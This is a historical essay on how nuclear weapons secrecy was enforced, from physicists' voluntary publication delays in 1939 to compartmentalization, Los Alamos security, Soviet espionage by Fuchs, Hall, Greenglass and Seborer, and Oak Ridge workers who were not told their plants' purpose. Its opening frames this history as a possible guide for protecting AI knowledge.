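# How nuclear weapons secrecy was enforced, and which of its methods could carry over to AI

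## What nuclear secrecy protected, and how many people it covered

Nuclear secrecy is the set of rules and habits that scientists and governments have used to try to keep knowledge of atomic weapons from spreading. It began among physicists in 1939. From 1942 the US Army enforced it on the Manhattan Project, the program that built the first atomic bombs, and in 1946 Congress wrote much of it into law. The Soviet Union developed its own version, which included towns closed to outsiders. Companies that build advanced AI now also hold knowledge that they and some governments want to keep from rivals, and some proposals for protecting it borrow from nuclear secrecy.

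Few people knew how the atomic bomb worked, but the Manhattan Project hired about 600,000 people, mostly through contractors. Most of them did not know what they were helping to make.

### What there was to hide

There were four things to hide: that a bomb was possible, how to make its materials, how to design the weapon, and that anyone was working on one.

The first was largely public before anyone tried to keep it secret. When a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split and release energy, which is called fission. If each split also releases neutrons that split further nuclei, a chain reaction follows. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), a history based on interviews and the physicists' papers, lists the discoveries that led to the bomb and finds that no single one revealed it. By the spring of 1939, physicists had published that uranium nuclei can split, that each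 split releases two or three neutrons, and that the part of uranium that splits is a rare form, uranium-235.

The physicists who read those papers still pictured a bomb as tons of natural uranium, and several of the best doubted that anyone would build one for many years. Two unpublished ideas from the spring of 1940 changed that. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, concluded that it was possible to separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb. Louis Turner, at Princeton, saw that a nuclear reactor could turn the common form of uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that would also split. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium-235 and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium.

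The bombing of Hiroshima revealed two of the four secrets, that the weapon worked and that a project had built it. The other two, the materials and the design, were still worth guarding. One design idea, implosion, uses ordinary explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates. According to a letter in the Princeton Alumni Weekly, a group of University of Pennsylvania physicists who had worked on radar and sonar during the war in 1946 submitted a book on fission for publication. Security concerns delayed it until 1948, and the group agreed to remove its discussion of implosion.

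Some insiders doubted that controlling knowledge was the best approach. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, argued after the war for a strategy that focused more on nuclear materials than on the information in documents (Wilson 2021, *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*).

Classified information is information that a government has marked as secret and that only authorized people may see. A security clearance is an official decision, made after a background investigation, that a person may receive it. Under the need-to-know rule, even a cleared person gets only the information the job requires. Compartmentalization applies the same idea to a whole organization by dividing work and information so that each person or group sees only its own part.

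By November 1945 the Manhattan Project's security manual had four levels of classified information: Top Secret, Secret, Confidential and Restricted. Restricted, the lowest, covered even "relatively unimportant administrative matters", according to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the rules. This level differs from Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear information that Congress created in 1946.

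### Physicists censor themselves, 1939–1940

None of this existed when Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, began asking colleagues to keep quiet. Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind then. They also found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

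Szilard learned of fission in New York in January 1939 and took his worry to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard later said that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while he himself thought it meant assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

The hardest person to reach was Frédéric Joliot, who led the fission work in Paris. Szilard wrote to him on February 2, 1939, warning of possible bombs and promising a cable if the Americans agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi wrote to him, describing the Columbia work without mentioning secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard's group had just found the same thing and sent its own papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics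 journal. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed for secrecy. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay publication.

The plan they cabled to Paris at the end of March was meant to let scientists delay publication without losing credit. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, so that the date of receipt proved who came first, but the journals would hold off printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists quickly backed the plan. A rival group in Washington soon agreed to it, as did John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, whose office handled nearly all important American physics papers. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also went along, though he doubted that it could work.

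Weart gives several reasons why Joliot rejected the plan to circulate papers privately instead of publishing them. Joliot believed in open science and expected industrial power long before any weapon. The French feared that others would publish first and that their funding would suffer. They had heard of the plan only from two Central European refugees loosely attached to the Columbia group, and would have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Bohr. They also doubted that privately circulated papers would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union.

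When an American news service reported that the Washington group had observed neutrons, the French thought the secret was already out, but those neutrons were a harmless side effect. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account released in August 1945, attributes the French refusal to one letter in the *Physical Review* that predated the agreement. In their cable of early April, the French instead cited the news report and Szilard's failure to send a cable he had promised. The broader reasons in Weart's list come mostly from the team's later recollections.

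Szilard still wanted to withhold the American papers. He argued that Joliot would have to give in, because the Americans would know Joliot's results while he would not know theirs. George Pegram, the Columbia group's senior physicist, decided that the attempt was hopeless, and the American papers were published. In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. It was somewhat too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. A British physicist decided to warn the government in London, and German scientists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office in Berlin. Joliot's refusal alone had broken the agreement, and the publication that followed helped start the official programs that Szilard had feared.

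When war began that autumn, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing this research, but American journals continued to print it. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to restrict publication. In April 1940 an admiral observing one of its meetings suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, but the government would not impose any itself.

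So they held papers back one at a time. The most consequential paper was about graphite. The kind of reactor they planned needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing them. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, measured carbon's absorption of neutrons and found it was very low, so graphite would work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, and Fermi lost his temper. But Pegram, who had changed his mind about secrecy, also asked him to withhold it, and Fermi complied.

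German scientists later made their own measurement, got it wrong, and turned from carbon to heavy water, a rare substance they never had enough of. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That seems fair, because silence left the Germans' own mistake uncorrected.

The plutonium secret was less well kept. In late May 1940 Turner sent Szilard a paper describing the route from common uranium to a new fissionable element, and Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publishing it. On June 15 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made neptunium, the first step on that route. They had not connected their work with fission. British scientists were annoyed and protested through their embassy.

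Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had already proposed a more orderly system. He suggested a censorship committee to the National Research Council, the working arm of the country's scientific academy, and became head of the committee's uranium subcommittee. Journal editors sent him papers they were unsure about publishing. He mailed them to the other members, collected their opinions and told the editor whether to print. Sensitive papers went to a limited number of researchers, with a promise of later publication under the original date. The arrangement had no legal force. The Smyth Report calls it "very successful" and adds that it was still nominally running in June 1945, though by then most physicists had gone into war work and almost no papers came in.

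Voluntary restraint could work because few people had to coordinate. In early 1939 only two groups in the world, in Paris and New York, were doing the key experiment on neutrons, which required ingenuity, a strong radioactive source and a particular interest in chain reactions. Most of the American results went through one editor. The war also gave scientists a motive to cooperate. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure.

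Secrecy was vulnerable if someone refused to take part or an author did not see why a result mattered. Reviewers also could not stop the scarcity of articles from giving the secrecy away. A Soviet specialist noticed that American journals were printing few articles on the atomic nucleus in 1940 and 1941 and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

### How compartmentalization began

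Fermi later remarked, perhaps partly in jest, that physicists, not generals or security officers, had started secrecy. Scientists also helped start compartmentalization, though many of them came to blame it on the Army.

In June 1940 President Roosevelt approved the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), a mostly civilian body that put scientists to work on military problems. Vannevar Bush, the president of the Carnegie Institution, chaired it. Many officers below the top ranks were skeptical, and the committee had to show them that academics could keep secrets. Its members and staff swore an oath of allegiance, and its chief investigators signed secrecy pledges. Key employees needed clearance from the Army or the Navy. The committee also ruled that people would receive only the classified information they needed for a particular task.

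*Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* argues, with good evidence, that leading scientific administrators imposed the compartmentalization rule to win the military's trust. General Leslie Groves, whom scientists remembered as the author of the Manhattan Project's restrictions, testified in 1954 that the Army had not really dealt with security matters before he took charge in late 1942. The NDRC's secretary later wrote that such rigid compartmentalization had not been needed, but that it had probably made the armed services readier to share their secrets. The rule was therefore adopted at least as much to reassure the military as for any proven ability to stop leaks.

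When the Army took over the bomb project in 1942, it kept compartmentalization and made it stricter. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* records two rules: people could have information only if they needed it to do their jobs, and only as much of it as their jobs required. The civilian committees had applied compartmentalization mainly to research, but the Army extended it to almost everything. It even split up factory blueprints so that no single reader could work out what the plant was for.

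Szilard, who had done more than anyone to start nuclear secrecy, became one of the sharpest critics of compartmentalization. In December 1945 he told a Senate committee that it had kept American scientists from realizing in the fall of 1940 that they could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb. British scientists, who were free to compare notes, worked it out and told Washington in mid-1941. Szilard said that without this delay the United States would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe.

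Nobody can test that claim, and it probably attributes too much to one cause. But there is other evidence of delay. Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the uranium committee, did not pass on an early draft of the British report, and Breit was secretive about research directly relevant to the bomb. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* concludes that they probably delayed the American effort significantly.

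### How many people the secrecy covered

Published head counts for the Manhattan Project differ by a factor of five, mostly because they measure different things. The best guide is *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013), which uses the project's own formerly secret personnel records.

The Manhattan Project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944. Because of turnover, total hires were much higher, at about 610,000 by the end of 1946, a figure Wellerstein reads off a chart. More than 560,000 people had left by then. Construction crews at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, lost an average of 20 percent of their workers every month. At Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, the monthly average was 17 percent for construction workers and 6.6 percent for those running the plants. At 17 percent a month, an employer has to hire about 200 replacements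 a year to keep 100 posts filled.

The numbers are fairly consistent. Subtracting departures from hires leaves somewhat fewer than 50,000 people, and the Manhattan District, the Army organization that ran the project, counted about 41,000 still employed at the end of 1946.

Wellerstein estimates that it took about 485,000 people to make the wartime bombs, excluding everyone hired after August 1945. The estimate assumes a steady 17 percent monthly turnover across the whole project, and it may count some people twice, since a worker who quit one site and joined another appears as two hires. The National Academies' *Evaluation of Manhattan Project Records for Veteran Health and Exposure Assessments* (2025) gives a range of 500,000 to 600,000, but it draws on Wellerstein's work and so is not an independent check.

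Wellerstein estimates that Los Alamos employed a couple of thousand people at most, under 2 percent of the peak workforce, so it is barely visible on the employment chart.

Most of the people who knew the weapon's design were among that couple of thousand, though not everyone at Los Alamos knew it. A larger group, including senior officials and many scientists at other laboratories, knew the purpose but not the design. A June 1943 agreement, for instance, barred Los Alamos and the Chicago laboratory that worked on reactors from exchanging information about weapons.

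This second group also included many people the project did not employ. Oppenheimer told the Senate in 1945 that a year earlier practically every physicist in the country had known what Los Alamos was doing, because they could guess it from the gathering of so many talented scientists in so remote a place. They kept quiet because they thought it was in the national interest. Even the government's *Minerals Yearbook* for 1943 reported that most of the year's uranium had gone to physics laboratories for research on isotopes "as a source of energy".

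The great majority of the half million people knew neither the bomb's design nor the purpose of their work. According to the Manhattan District's personnel history, this made it harder to keep workers from quitting, because managers could not use the most obvious argument, that the work mattered, and explain why.

The size of the workforce is therefore a poor guide to how many people held the secret, and a method that suited a few hundred designers might have been useless or unnecessary for a construction crew. To judge which methods could work elsewhere, it helps to ask whether each one depended on few people knowing the secret and whether it depended on the state being the employer. The answers are fairly clear for the physicists' self-censorship of 1940. It relied heavily on small numbers, since a handful of laboratories and editors could reach everyone who mattered. State employment played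 no part, because the key papers came from university scientists and the government had declined to take part.

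## Los Alamos: scientists who knew the purpose, behind a fence

Scientists at Los Alamos could talk to one another more freely than almost anyone else on the Manhattan Project. In exchange they lived on a guarded mesa in New Mexico, where censors read their mail and the Army limited where they could go.

According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, General Groves first planned a military laboratory with the scientists in uniform as officers. Oppenheimer did not much mind, but many of the people he was trying to recruit strongly opposed it. Groves backed down, and Los Alamos became a civilian laboratory on an Army post, though he kept the right to militarize it later. Oppenheimer insisted on free discussion inside the laboratory and conceded that this would require tight controls against leaks.

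Physicists had done most of the early fission research at universities. *Documents from Restricted Data*, Wellerstein's annotated collection of archival papers, traces the choice of an isolated site to a fear that information would leak too easily from universities to be controlled.

### Fences, censors and bodyguards

Even new recruits had trouble finding Los Alamos. Nicholas Metropolis, who arrived in early 1943, had only a packet of cryptic instructions that led him to an unmarked office in Santa Fe. Someone behind the door asked whether he was expected, then sent him to a second office at 109 East Palace Street, where Dorothy McKibbin received new arrivals and arranged their trip to the mesa.

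One fence enclosed the whole community, and a second fence inside it surrounded the Technical Area, where the scientists worked. The inner fence was 9½ feet of woven wire topped with barbed wire, with an automatic alarm and 159 floodlights. Military police guarded every entrance. All residents carried passes, and those in the Technical Area also wore badges whose color showed how much access they had. Some outlying test sites admitted only people whose names and badge numbers were on a list, and at two of them a solid board fence blocked the view.

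The scientists often forgot to lock up documents, and night patrols confiscated about thirty a week. Oppenheimer, who was in charge of security inside the Technical Area, worried that these lapses would give the Army a reason to take it over.

From December 1943 censors read all personal mail, and the authorities told residents so. The security office also reviewed every telegram and listened to some long-distance telephone calls. The censors removed anything about the site's location or work, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014). When Richard Feynman, a young theoretical physicist, sent his wife coded puzzles, security officials questioned him and asked him to stop.

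At first, residents could leave the immediate area only in an emergency. In the fall of 1944 the authorities began allowing trips nearby, though not to Santa Fe or Albuquerque, and Army agents kept watch in the surrounding towns. Scientists who wanted to visit another laboratory needed permission from Oppenheimer and clearance from the security office. The best-known scientists traveled under code names. Oppenheimer's was James Oberhelm.

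The ban on visiting the two cities was not absolute. Feynman went to Albuquerque almost every week to see his wife. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist spying for the Soviet Union, met his courier, Harry Gold, on a bridge in Santa Fe, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spies*.

A few scientists also had bodyguards. Army counterintelligence agents almost always accompanied Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory. The officer who thought of this suggested that the agents also work as drivers, to disguise their role and make accidents less likely.

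Bodyguards could also keep watch on the people they protected. In June 1943 a counterintelligence officer who suspected Oppenheimer of communist ties recommended assigning him two bodyguards. He would be told they were there to protect him from enemy agents, but they would also keep a check on him, according to the National Counterintelligence Center. Agents also followed Niels Bohr, who used the name Nicholas Baker on his American visits. One reported in 1944 that Bohr and his son Aage were extremely absent-minded and had wandered into traffic, where only an agent's quick action kept a car from hitting them.

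### Who could tell what to whom

Oppenheimer set out the laboratory's rules on June 21, 1943, in a memo titled "Dissemination of Information". Wellerstein describes it as an attempt to compromise between the complete exchange of information that most of the scientists preferred and the strict compartmentalization Groves demanded.

The rules in force by that month were fairly loose, according to the Department of Energy. People could see a document if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets. Someone who knows which facts are sensitive is less likely to reveal them by accident. Group leaders could grant access to particular pieces of information. Division leaders, who ranked above them, could give general access to anyone with the right clearance by writing a recommendation. The library kept a list of who could read which secret documents. The laboratory had no rules for conversation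 but urged everyone to think before speaking.

These freedoms were mainly for the scientific staff. Carr (2020), a historian at the laboratory, explains in *Oscar Seborer* that the need-to-know rule applied in full to everyone else. Outside workers knew even less. In the spring of 1945, 200 employees of an Albuquerque construction firm, working 30 days at a stretch, helped prepare the desert site for Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb. Neither they nor the firm's owner knew what the site was for, according to Carr (2021) in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*.

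The most visible sign of openness was the weekly colloquium, where scientists from different parts of the laboratory heard about each other's problems. Groves complained that it involved too much discussion of the project as a whole. Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They compromised by admitting the scientific staff and keeping out technicians and other employees. Groves still forbade discussion of engineering details at Chicago and Oak Ridge, or of production schedules, although the bomb designers badly needed this information.

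On June 29, 1943, eight days after Oppenheimer's memo, President Roosevelt wrote to him that the program had to be "even more drastically guarded" than other secret weapons work. Groves later told the Senate that all his security measures followed written instructions from Roosevelt.

Exchanges with other laboratories were much more restricted. In June 1943 Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed that Chicago and Los Alamos would share only information that would benefit the work at both. Taken literally, this excluded anything that only one laboratory needed. The agreement also barred them from sharing information about weapons, the reactors that would produce plutonium, and the timetables for various parts of the project.

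The agreement named the people at each laboratory who could exchange information, which they could do through formal reports, secret letters, or visits and conferences. For the most sensitive matters, and whenever there was serious doubt, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago. Any exchange the agreement did not cover needed special permission from Groves or the district engineer, who ran the project day to day.

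The agreement's stated aim was to keep the exchange "as rapid and effective" as possible, but Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, thought the proposed rules might be too strict. In the weeks after the rules took effect, Oppenheimer and Edward Teller worried that Los Alamos did not have good enough channels to the other sites.

Scientists also went around the rules. Leo Szilard, who worked at Chicago, testified in 1945 that men from other sites had come to his office and told him things he was not supposed to know. They asked only that he not name them to the Army. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* reprints this testimony. Szilard was a committed opponent of the system, but his account is more credible because he was admitting to breaking the rules himself.

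Groves compartmentalized the project for security and to keep scientists on their own tasks. He called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" because people could not reveal what they did not know. In 1954 he testified that he had not told the project's scientific leaders about all of it because there was too much to interest them and they would have gone "frittering from one thing to another". He believed compartmentalization made the whole project more efficient.

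In his memoirs, Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, recalled saying in 1950 that an organization like the Manhattan Project needed a degree of secrecy, possible only in wartime, to protect its leaders from interference. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* takes this as a hint that Groves's strict controls also protected his authority.

Edward Condon thought even the Los Alamos version of compartmentalization went too far. Oppenheimer recruited Condon, a prominent physicist at the Westinghouse Research Laboratories, in 1943. Condon clashed with Groves over security and soon resigned, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Edward Condon*. After about a month at Los Alamos, he had decided he could do more for the war at Westinghouse. He wrote that the security policy depressed him and was like trying to do an extremely hard job "with three hands tied behind your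 back". He objected to compartments within the project but did not object to keeping secrets from the outside world.

### Four spies

At least four people at Los Alamos passed information to the Soviet Union: Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. All four worked there, so they were already allowed inside the fence.

Fuchs did the most damage. He had been a Communist Party member in Germany before he fled the Nazis. Britain cleared him for its own bomb project despite concerns at MI5, its domestic security service, after the physicist Rudolf Peierls vouched for him, according to *'What did you do to them Klaus?'* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023). He then came to the United States with a British mission. The Manhattan District accepted Britain's assurance that he was trustworthy "without further inquiry", according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by Congress's Joint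 Committee on Atomic Energy.

In New York in 1944, Klaus Fuchs was one of three British scientists with full access to Columbia University's work on gaseous diffusion, a way of separating uranium-235 that Oak Ridge later used. He moved to Los Alamos that August and worked on implosion. As a member of the scientific staff, he could attend meetings that brought the divisions together, and he knew at least something about the work of every division. The congressional committee concluded that nobody had withheld any Los Alamos information from him.

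Oppenheimer's rules were relatively open, but stricter ones might not have made much difference to what Klaus Fuchs gave away. In his confession of January 27, 1950, part of which appears in the National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, Fuchs said that at first he had passed on mainly the results of his own work. He thought the worst thing he had done was to reveal the principle of the plutonium bomb's design. That bomb used implosion, his own field. Under a stricter need-to-know rule he would have learned less about other people's work, but he would still have known much of what mattered most.

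The National Counterintelligence Center's history dates Fuchs's disclosures about the bomb from June 1945 until his arrest in 1950, but he began spying earlier and stopped passing information sooner. A catalog entry from Britain's National Archives records that he volunteered to the Soviets in 1942. Gold contacted him in early 1944, before he moved to Los Alamos. Fuchs said he last handed over information in February or March 1949.

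MI5 put Fuchs under surveillance for several months in 1947 and found nothing, because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts. In 1949 American security officials sent Britain a lead that a member of the British group in the United States had passed documents to the Soviets in 1944. Investigators narrowed the suspects to Fuchs and Peierls, and then Fuchs confessed. His conviction rested entirely on that confession, and he was sentenced to 14 years in prison.

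The committee estimated in 1951 that Fuchs, Greenglass and two spies or suspected spies from the Canadian and British programs had together advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. It had no Soviet records, so the figure is only an informed guess. Better evidence that Fuchs's help mattered comes from Yuli Khariton, a leading Soviet bomb scientist, who wrote after the Cold War that the whole Soviet people should be deeply grateful to Fuchs.

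Hall had graduated from Harvard at 18 and was the youngest scientist at Los Alamos. He worked on the plutonium bomb and gave the Soviets information about implosion and other parts of the design. He and Fuchs did not know about each other, so the Soviets could use each man's account to check the other's.

The public learned about Hall only in 1995, when the US government released Soviet cables that its codebreakers had deciphered. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, argue that Soviet intelligence had tried to protect him by inventing another spy, "Perseus", whose description did not fit him. Hall was never prosecuted. He made a guarded admission in 1997 and died in 1999.

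Greenglass was an Army machinist who had joined the Young Communist League in 1938. The Army sent him to Los Alamos in the summer of 1944, and he worked there on molds for the explosive charges that squeezed the plutonium. He gave Gold sketches and written descriptions of this work, and a list of people at Los Alamos who he thought might agree to spy. He also testified that he had passed on a diagram of the bomb with an explanation.

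The committee concluded from Greenglass's testimony that he had been able to learn far more than his job as a machinist required. Carr considers the information he could offer useful but limited. Both may be right, since a machinist could overhear a lot without understanding the physics. Fuchs's description of his courier helped the FBI find Gold, who was arrested in May 1950. Gold's information led agents to Greenglass the following month.

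Seborer's case took much longer to come out. He had studied electrical engineering before joining the Army in 1942, and the Army assigned him to the Manhattan Project because of this training. After a posting at Oak Ridge, he arrived at Los Alamos in December 1944 and worked on the circuits that set off all the bomb's detonators at once. He was also at the Trinity test, in a unit that measured its seismic effects.

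Nobody knows exactly what Seborer passed on. His contact, a lawyer named Isidore Needleman, told a friend in 1955 that Seborer had handed over the "formula" for the bomb. But a 1947 Soviet intelligence message described Seborer's spy group, formed in 1945, as having "hardly been used". Klehr and Haynes think the group may have supplied information to a different Soviet agency before then.

Carr rejects a claim in the *New York Times* that Seborer probably knew more than the other three and played a crucial role in the Soviet bomb. He argues that Seborer was almost certainly not on the scientific staff, and so would have seen only information related to his own groups' work. That information covered important electronics, but probably little of the bomb's physics, and not how to make its materials.

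The limits were imperfect. In 1956 the head of security at Los Alamos confirmed that wartime rules had allowed safes to stay open while someone with access to the papers watched them. He also thought that a person who knew a little nuclear physics could have worked out the basic idea of implosion from what was available in Seborer's postwar division. Carr's argument is still convincing, because building a bomb requires much more knowledge than that basic idea.

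The FBI first learned of Seborer's spying from Needleman's friend, who was an FBI informant. By then Seborer had left the country. He and three relatives had sailed for Europe in July 1951 and defected to the Soviet bloc the following year. The FBI investigated cautiously to avoid exposing its informant. The public did not learn of the case until 2019.

According to the National Counterintelligence Center's account, project agents learned of the espionage at Los Alamos in late summer 1945. They may have learned that something was wrong, but Fuchs did not become a prime suspect until 1949. Carr judges that security officials on the whole did remarkably well at an impossible task. That is fair for the Axis countries, since project leaders found no evidence that Germany or Japan had spied on the project, but it is too generous if it includes the Soviet Union, which had detailed reports on implosion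 from two scientists who worked on the bomb.

The need-to-know rule probably limited what Seborer could learn. It limited Fuchs much less, because his job was to understand the weapon. To stop him, officials would have had to identify him as a spy before they let him in.

### What outsiders worked out

Some outsiders worked out the project's purpose without a spy's help. In late 1945 Harold Urey, a chemist who had worked on the project, told the Senate that the purpose had been "quite obvious" to scientific friends who were not part of it. Isolation made it harder for information to leave Los Alamos, but it also drew other physicists' attention to the place, as Oppenheimer testified.

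Vannevar Bush had anticipated this problem. In February 1942 he wrote that if a bomb began to look practical, it might be wise to bring almost every American physicist who knew the subject into the work and put them "under thorough control". The Army never went that far, and the physicists left outside the work were free to guess about it.

Foreign scientists could guess the purpose too. In January 1945 seven prominent Indian scientists came to the United States on a cultural exchange arranged through Britain's Royal Society. They somehow learned that the country was making atomic bombs and asked to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee. Alarmed security officials tried to find out who had told them. The visitors resented the inquiry and said they had deduced it, as any technically trained person might have. Wellerstein leaves open whether there was a leak. The visitors' explanation is plausible,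 given how much Urey's friends had worked out.

Rumors also reached Congress. In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel of Michigan, who wanted to know what the money was for, described them in a letter to the secretary of war. He had heard that a Harvard scientist had sold the president on "breaking down the atom", and that a barrel of the result would destroy Berlin and keep it burning for a year.

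The Army also had to hide the Trinity explosion, which would be visible over a wide area. Officials scheduled the test for 4 a.m., when most people nearby would be asleep. They prepared two false press releases, both blaming an explosion at an ammunition dump. The second, for use if radioactive fallout forced an evacuation, added that the dump had contained gas shells.

None of these outsiders is known to have worked out the bomb's design. Los Alamos protected that secret fairly well from people who had no source inside, but many physicists knew or guessed the laboratory's purpose.

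The bargain depended on the laboratory's small size, which let censors read everyone's mail and let scientists meet every week. It depended less on the state employing the scientists, since they had refused to become officers. But it did need state power. The Army controlled the site, opened the mail and sent soldiers such as Greenglass and Seborer to work there. A private laboratory could copy the colloquium and the badges much more easily than the censorship and the travel limits.

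## Oak Ridge: tens of thousands of workers who were not told

Oak Ridge was too big to use the arrangement at Los Alamos, where scientists knew what they were making and put up with fences and censors in return. The Tennessee site had more than 75,000 workers and residents, according to the National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls*. The Army told most of them almost nothing about what the plants made.

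One of those plants, Y-12, separated uranium-235 from the heavier, more common form of uranium. Its machines, called calutrons, sent a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bent the path of the lighter uranium-235 atoms more sharply, so the two forms landed in different places. Tennessee Eastman, a private company, ran the plant's 1,152 calutrons. In August 1945 it had 22,482 people at Y-12, many of them 18-year-old women, according to Blue Ridge Country's *Girl Power, Circa 1940*.

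### Dividing up the work

To back up its two need-to-know rules, the Manhattan District told managers to organize employees into small teams wherever possible, each working on its own part of the job. Members of one team could not inspect another team's work or discuss it.

According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the Army applied the same idea to documents and purchasing. It divided up the plants' blueprints and barred commercial firms from making and assembling a piece of equipment in the same place. When the plants were about to start up, managers had to split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers, so that no supplier could easily work out what the materials were for. The main sites and materials had code names, such as "94" for plutonium.

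Workers needed some explanation of their work, and officials gave people at Y-12 a plausible but false one. According to an account published by the Y-12 National Security Complex, officials told operators that they were making a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction, and that it would be very important in the war. Gladys Owens remembered being told even less. On the last day of her training, a man obviously in authority said he could only tell the class how to do the job, and that "if our enemy gets it first, God help us!" The complex's *Both construction and operations continue to increase* reports that she still remembered his words 60 years later.

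The Army applied its rules to politicians too. Groves said that nobody, including members of Congress, was to have access just because of an official position. This worked while the money came from existing War Department funds. By early 1944 the project expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, so Secretary of War Henry Stimson and two colleagues briefed three House leaders in February and four senators in June. Most other members approved the money without knowing what it was for.

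### A shift at Y-12

Ruth Huddleston was 18 and working in a hosiery mill when other women there suggested that she apply to Oak Ridge. She and her father both got jobs. She describes her work in *Ruth Huddleston's Interview*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

Her day began with a bus ride of about eight miles to the gate, where guards came aboard to check everyone's badges. Guards checked the workers again as they got off at the plant entrance and once more as they went in.

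Inside, she sat on a stool in front of a "cubicle", a tall metal panel covered with meters and knobs, in a room with perhaps 20 or 30 other women. The calutron it controlled was in a separate room. If a needle moved too far either way, she turned a knob to bring it back. If that failed, she called a supervisor, who might have to shut the machine down. She told Blue Ridge Country that she was "always afraid to move", and she left the stool only for a drink or the bathroom, because the needles could go out of range at any moment.

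She worked eight-hour shifts that rotated among days, evenings and nights. Toward the end, managers asked for volunteers to work longer and didn't explain why. She told nobody at home what she did, and she could not have told them much. She doesn't remember any of the operators wondering aloud what they were making. In August 1945 her supervisor announced that the country had dropped an atomic bomb and that the operators had helped to make it.

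In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Gladys Evans' Interview*, Evans, another operator, said she tried to push the needle as high as it would go, because a higher reading meant more production. If she went too far, the machine cut out and she had to work four or six gauges back up. She wrote down her output about once an hour. Clerks in another office added up the figures, and troubleshooters watched for operators who were coasting.

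The plant could run this way because the operators' job was to raise a number, stay under a limit, and call for help when something went wrong. Supervisors could judge their work without telling them what the number measured. The difficult knowledge was needed by the people who designed and repaired the machine.

Scientists at Berkeley, where the calutron was invented, doubted that young women without technical training could operate it. Tennessee Eastman held a contest between the women and a group of scientists and engineers, and after a week the women had produced more. Ray Smith, Y-12's former historian, told Blue Ridge Country that the scientists kept trying to fix every small fault, so their machines never ran steadily. The women followed their training and left small faults alone. The story suggests that not knowing the purpose of the work didn't hurt the women's performance. It is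 weaker evidence that ignorance helped, since the women also had far more practice on these panels than most scientists.

Inside the plant, Evans wore a blue uniform and the chemical workers wore white, so anyone in the wrong area stood out. Yet she learned more than most. Before she became an operator, she had added up production figures in the records office. Shortly before the bombing, managers let operators look at the calutrons for about a minute. Through a small window she saw a glow like a rainbow, and couldn't imagine how it was making anything. Someone who didn't know the physics could see both the production figures and the machine without learning the secret.

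### Informants and people who disappeared

Security at Oak Ridge relied on people not knowing who was watching. Evans learned only decades later that her husband had been a part-time informant. She recalled that a neighbor was a serviceman working under cover in the plant, who secretly exchanged his plant paycheck for another. She also wondered whether some of the men who had asked her out to sit by the tennis courts were testing whether she would talk.

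Her suspicions about her dates may have been wrong, but undercover agents did work on the project. When suspected espionage cases seemed to increase in 1943, Groves picked counterintelligence officers to work undercover in offices, laboratories and plants. They set up listening posts and searched the records of suspects. Permanent surveillance squads followed people outside. The agents posed as electricians, exterminators and gamblers, among other things, according to the project's internal history, quoted in Aftergood (2014), *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*. One agent worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years.

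Several operators remembered colleagues who vanished from their jobs. The National Park Service says this was often because they had been too inquisitive. But Huddleston told Blue Ridge Country that people disappeared "a time or two" and that nobody knew whether they had been fired.

Ordinary turnover probably explains many of these disappearances. At the plants' average rate of 6.6 percent a month, a room of 20 to 30 operators would lose one or two people each month. Wellerstein reports that a little over 40 percent of those who left plant operations had been fired. Among construction workers, two people quit for each one employers dismissed. But managers did not need to fire many people for talking, as long as the remaining workers believed they could be fired for it.

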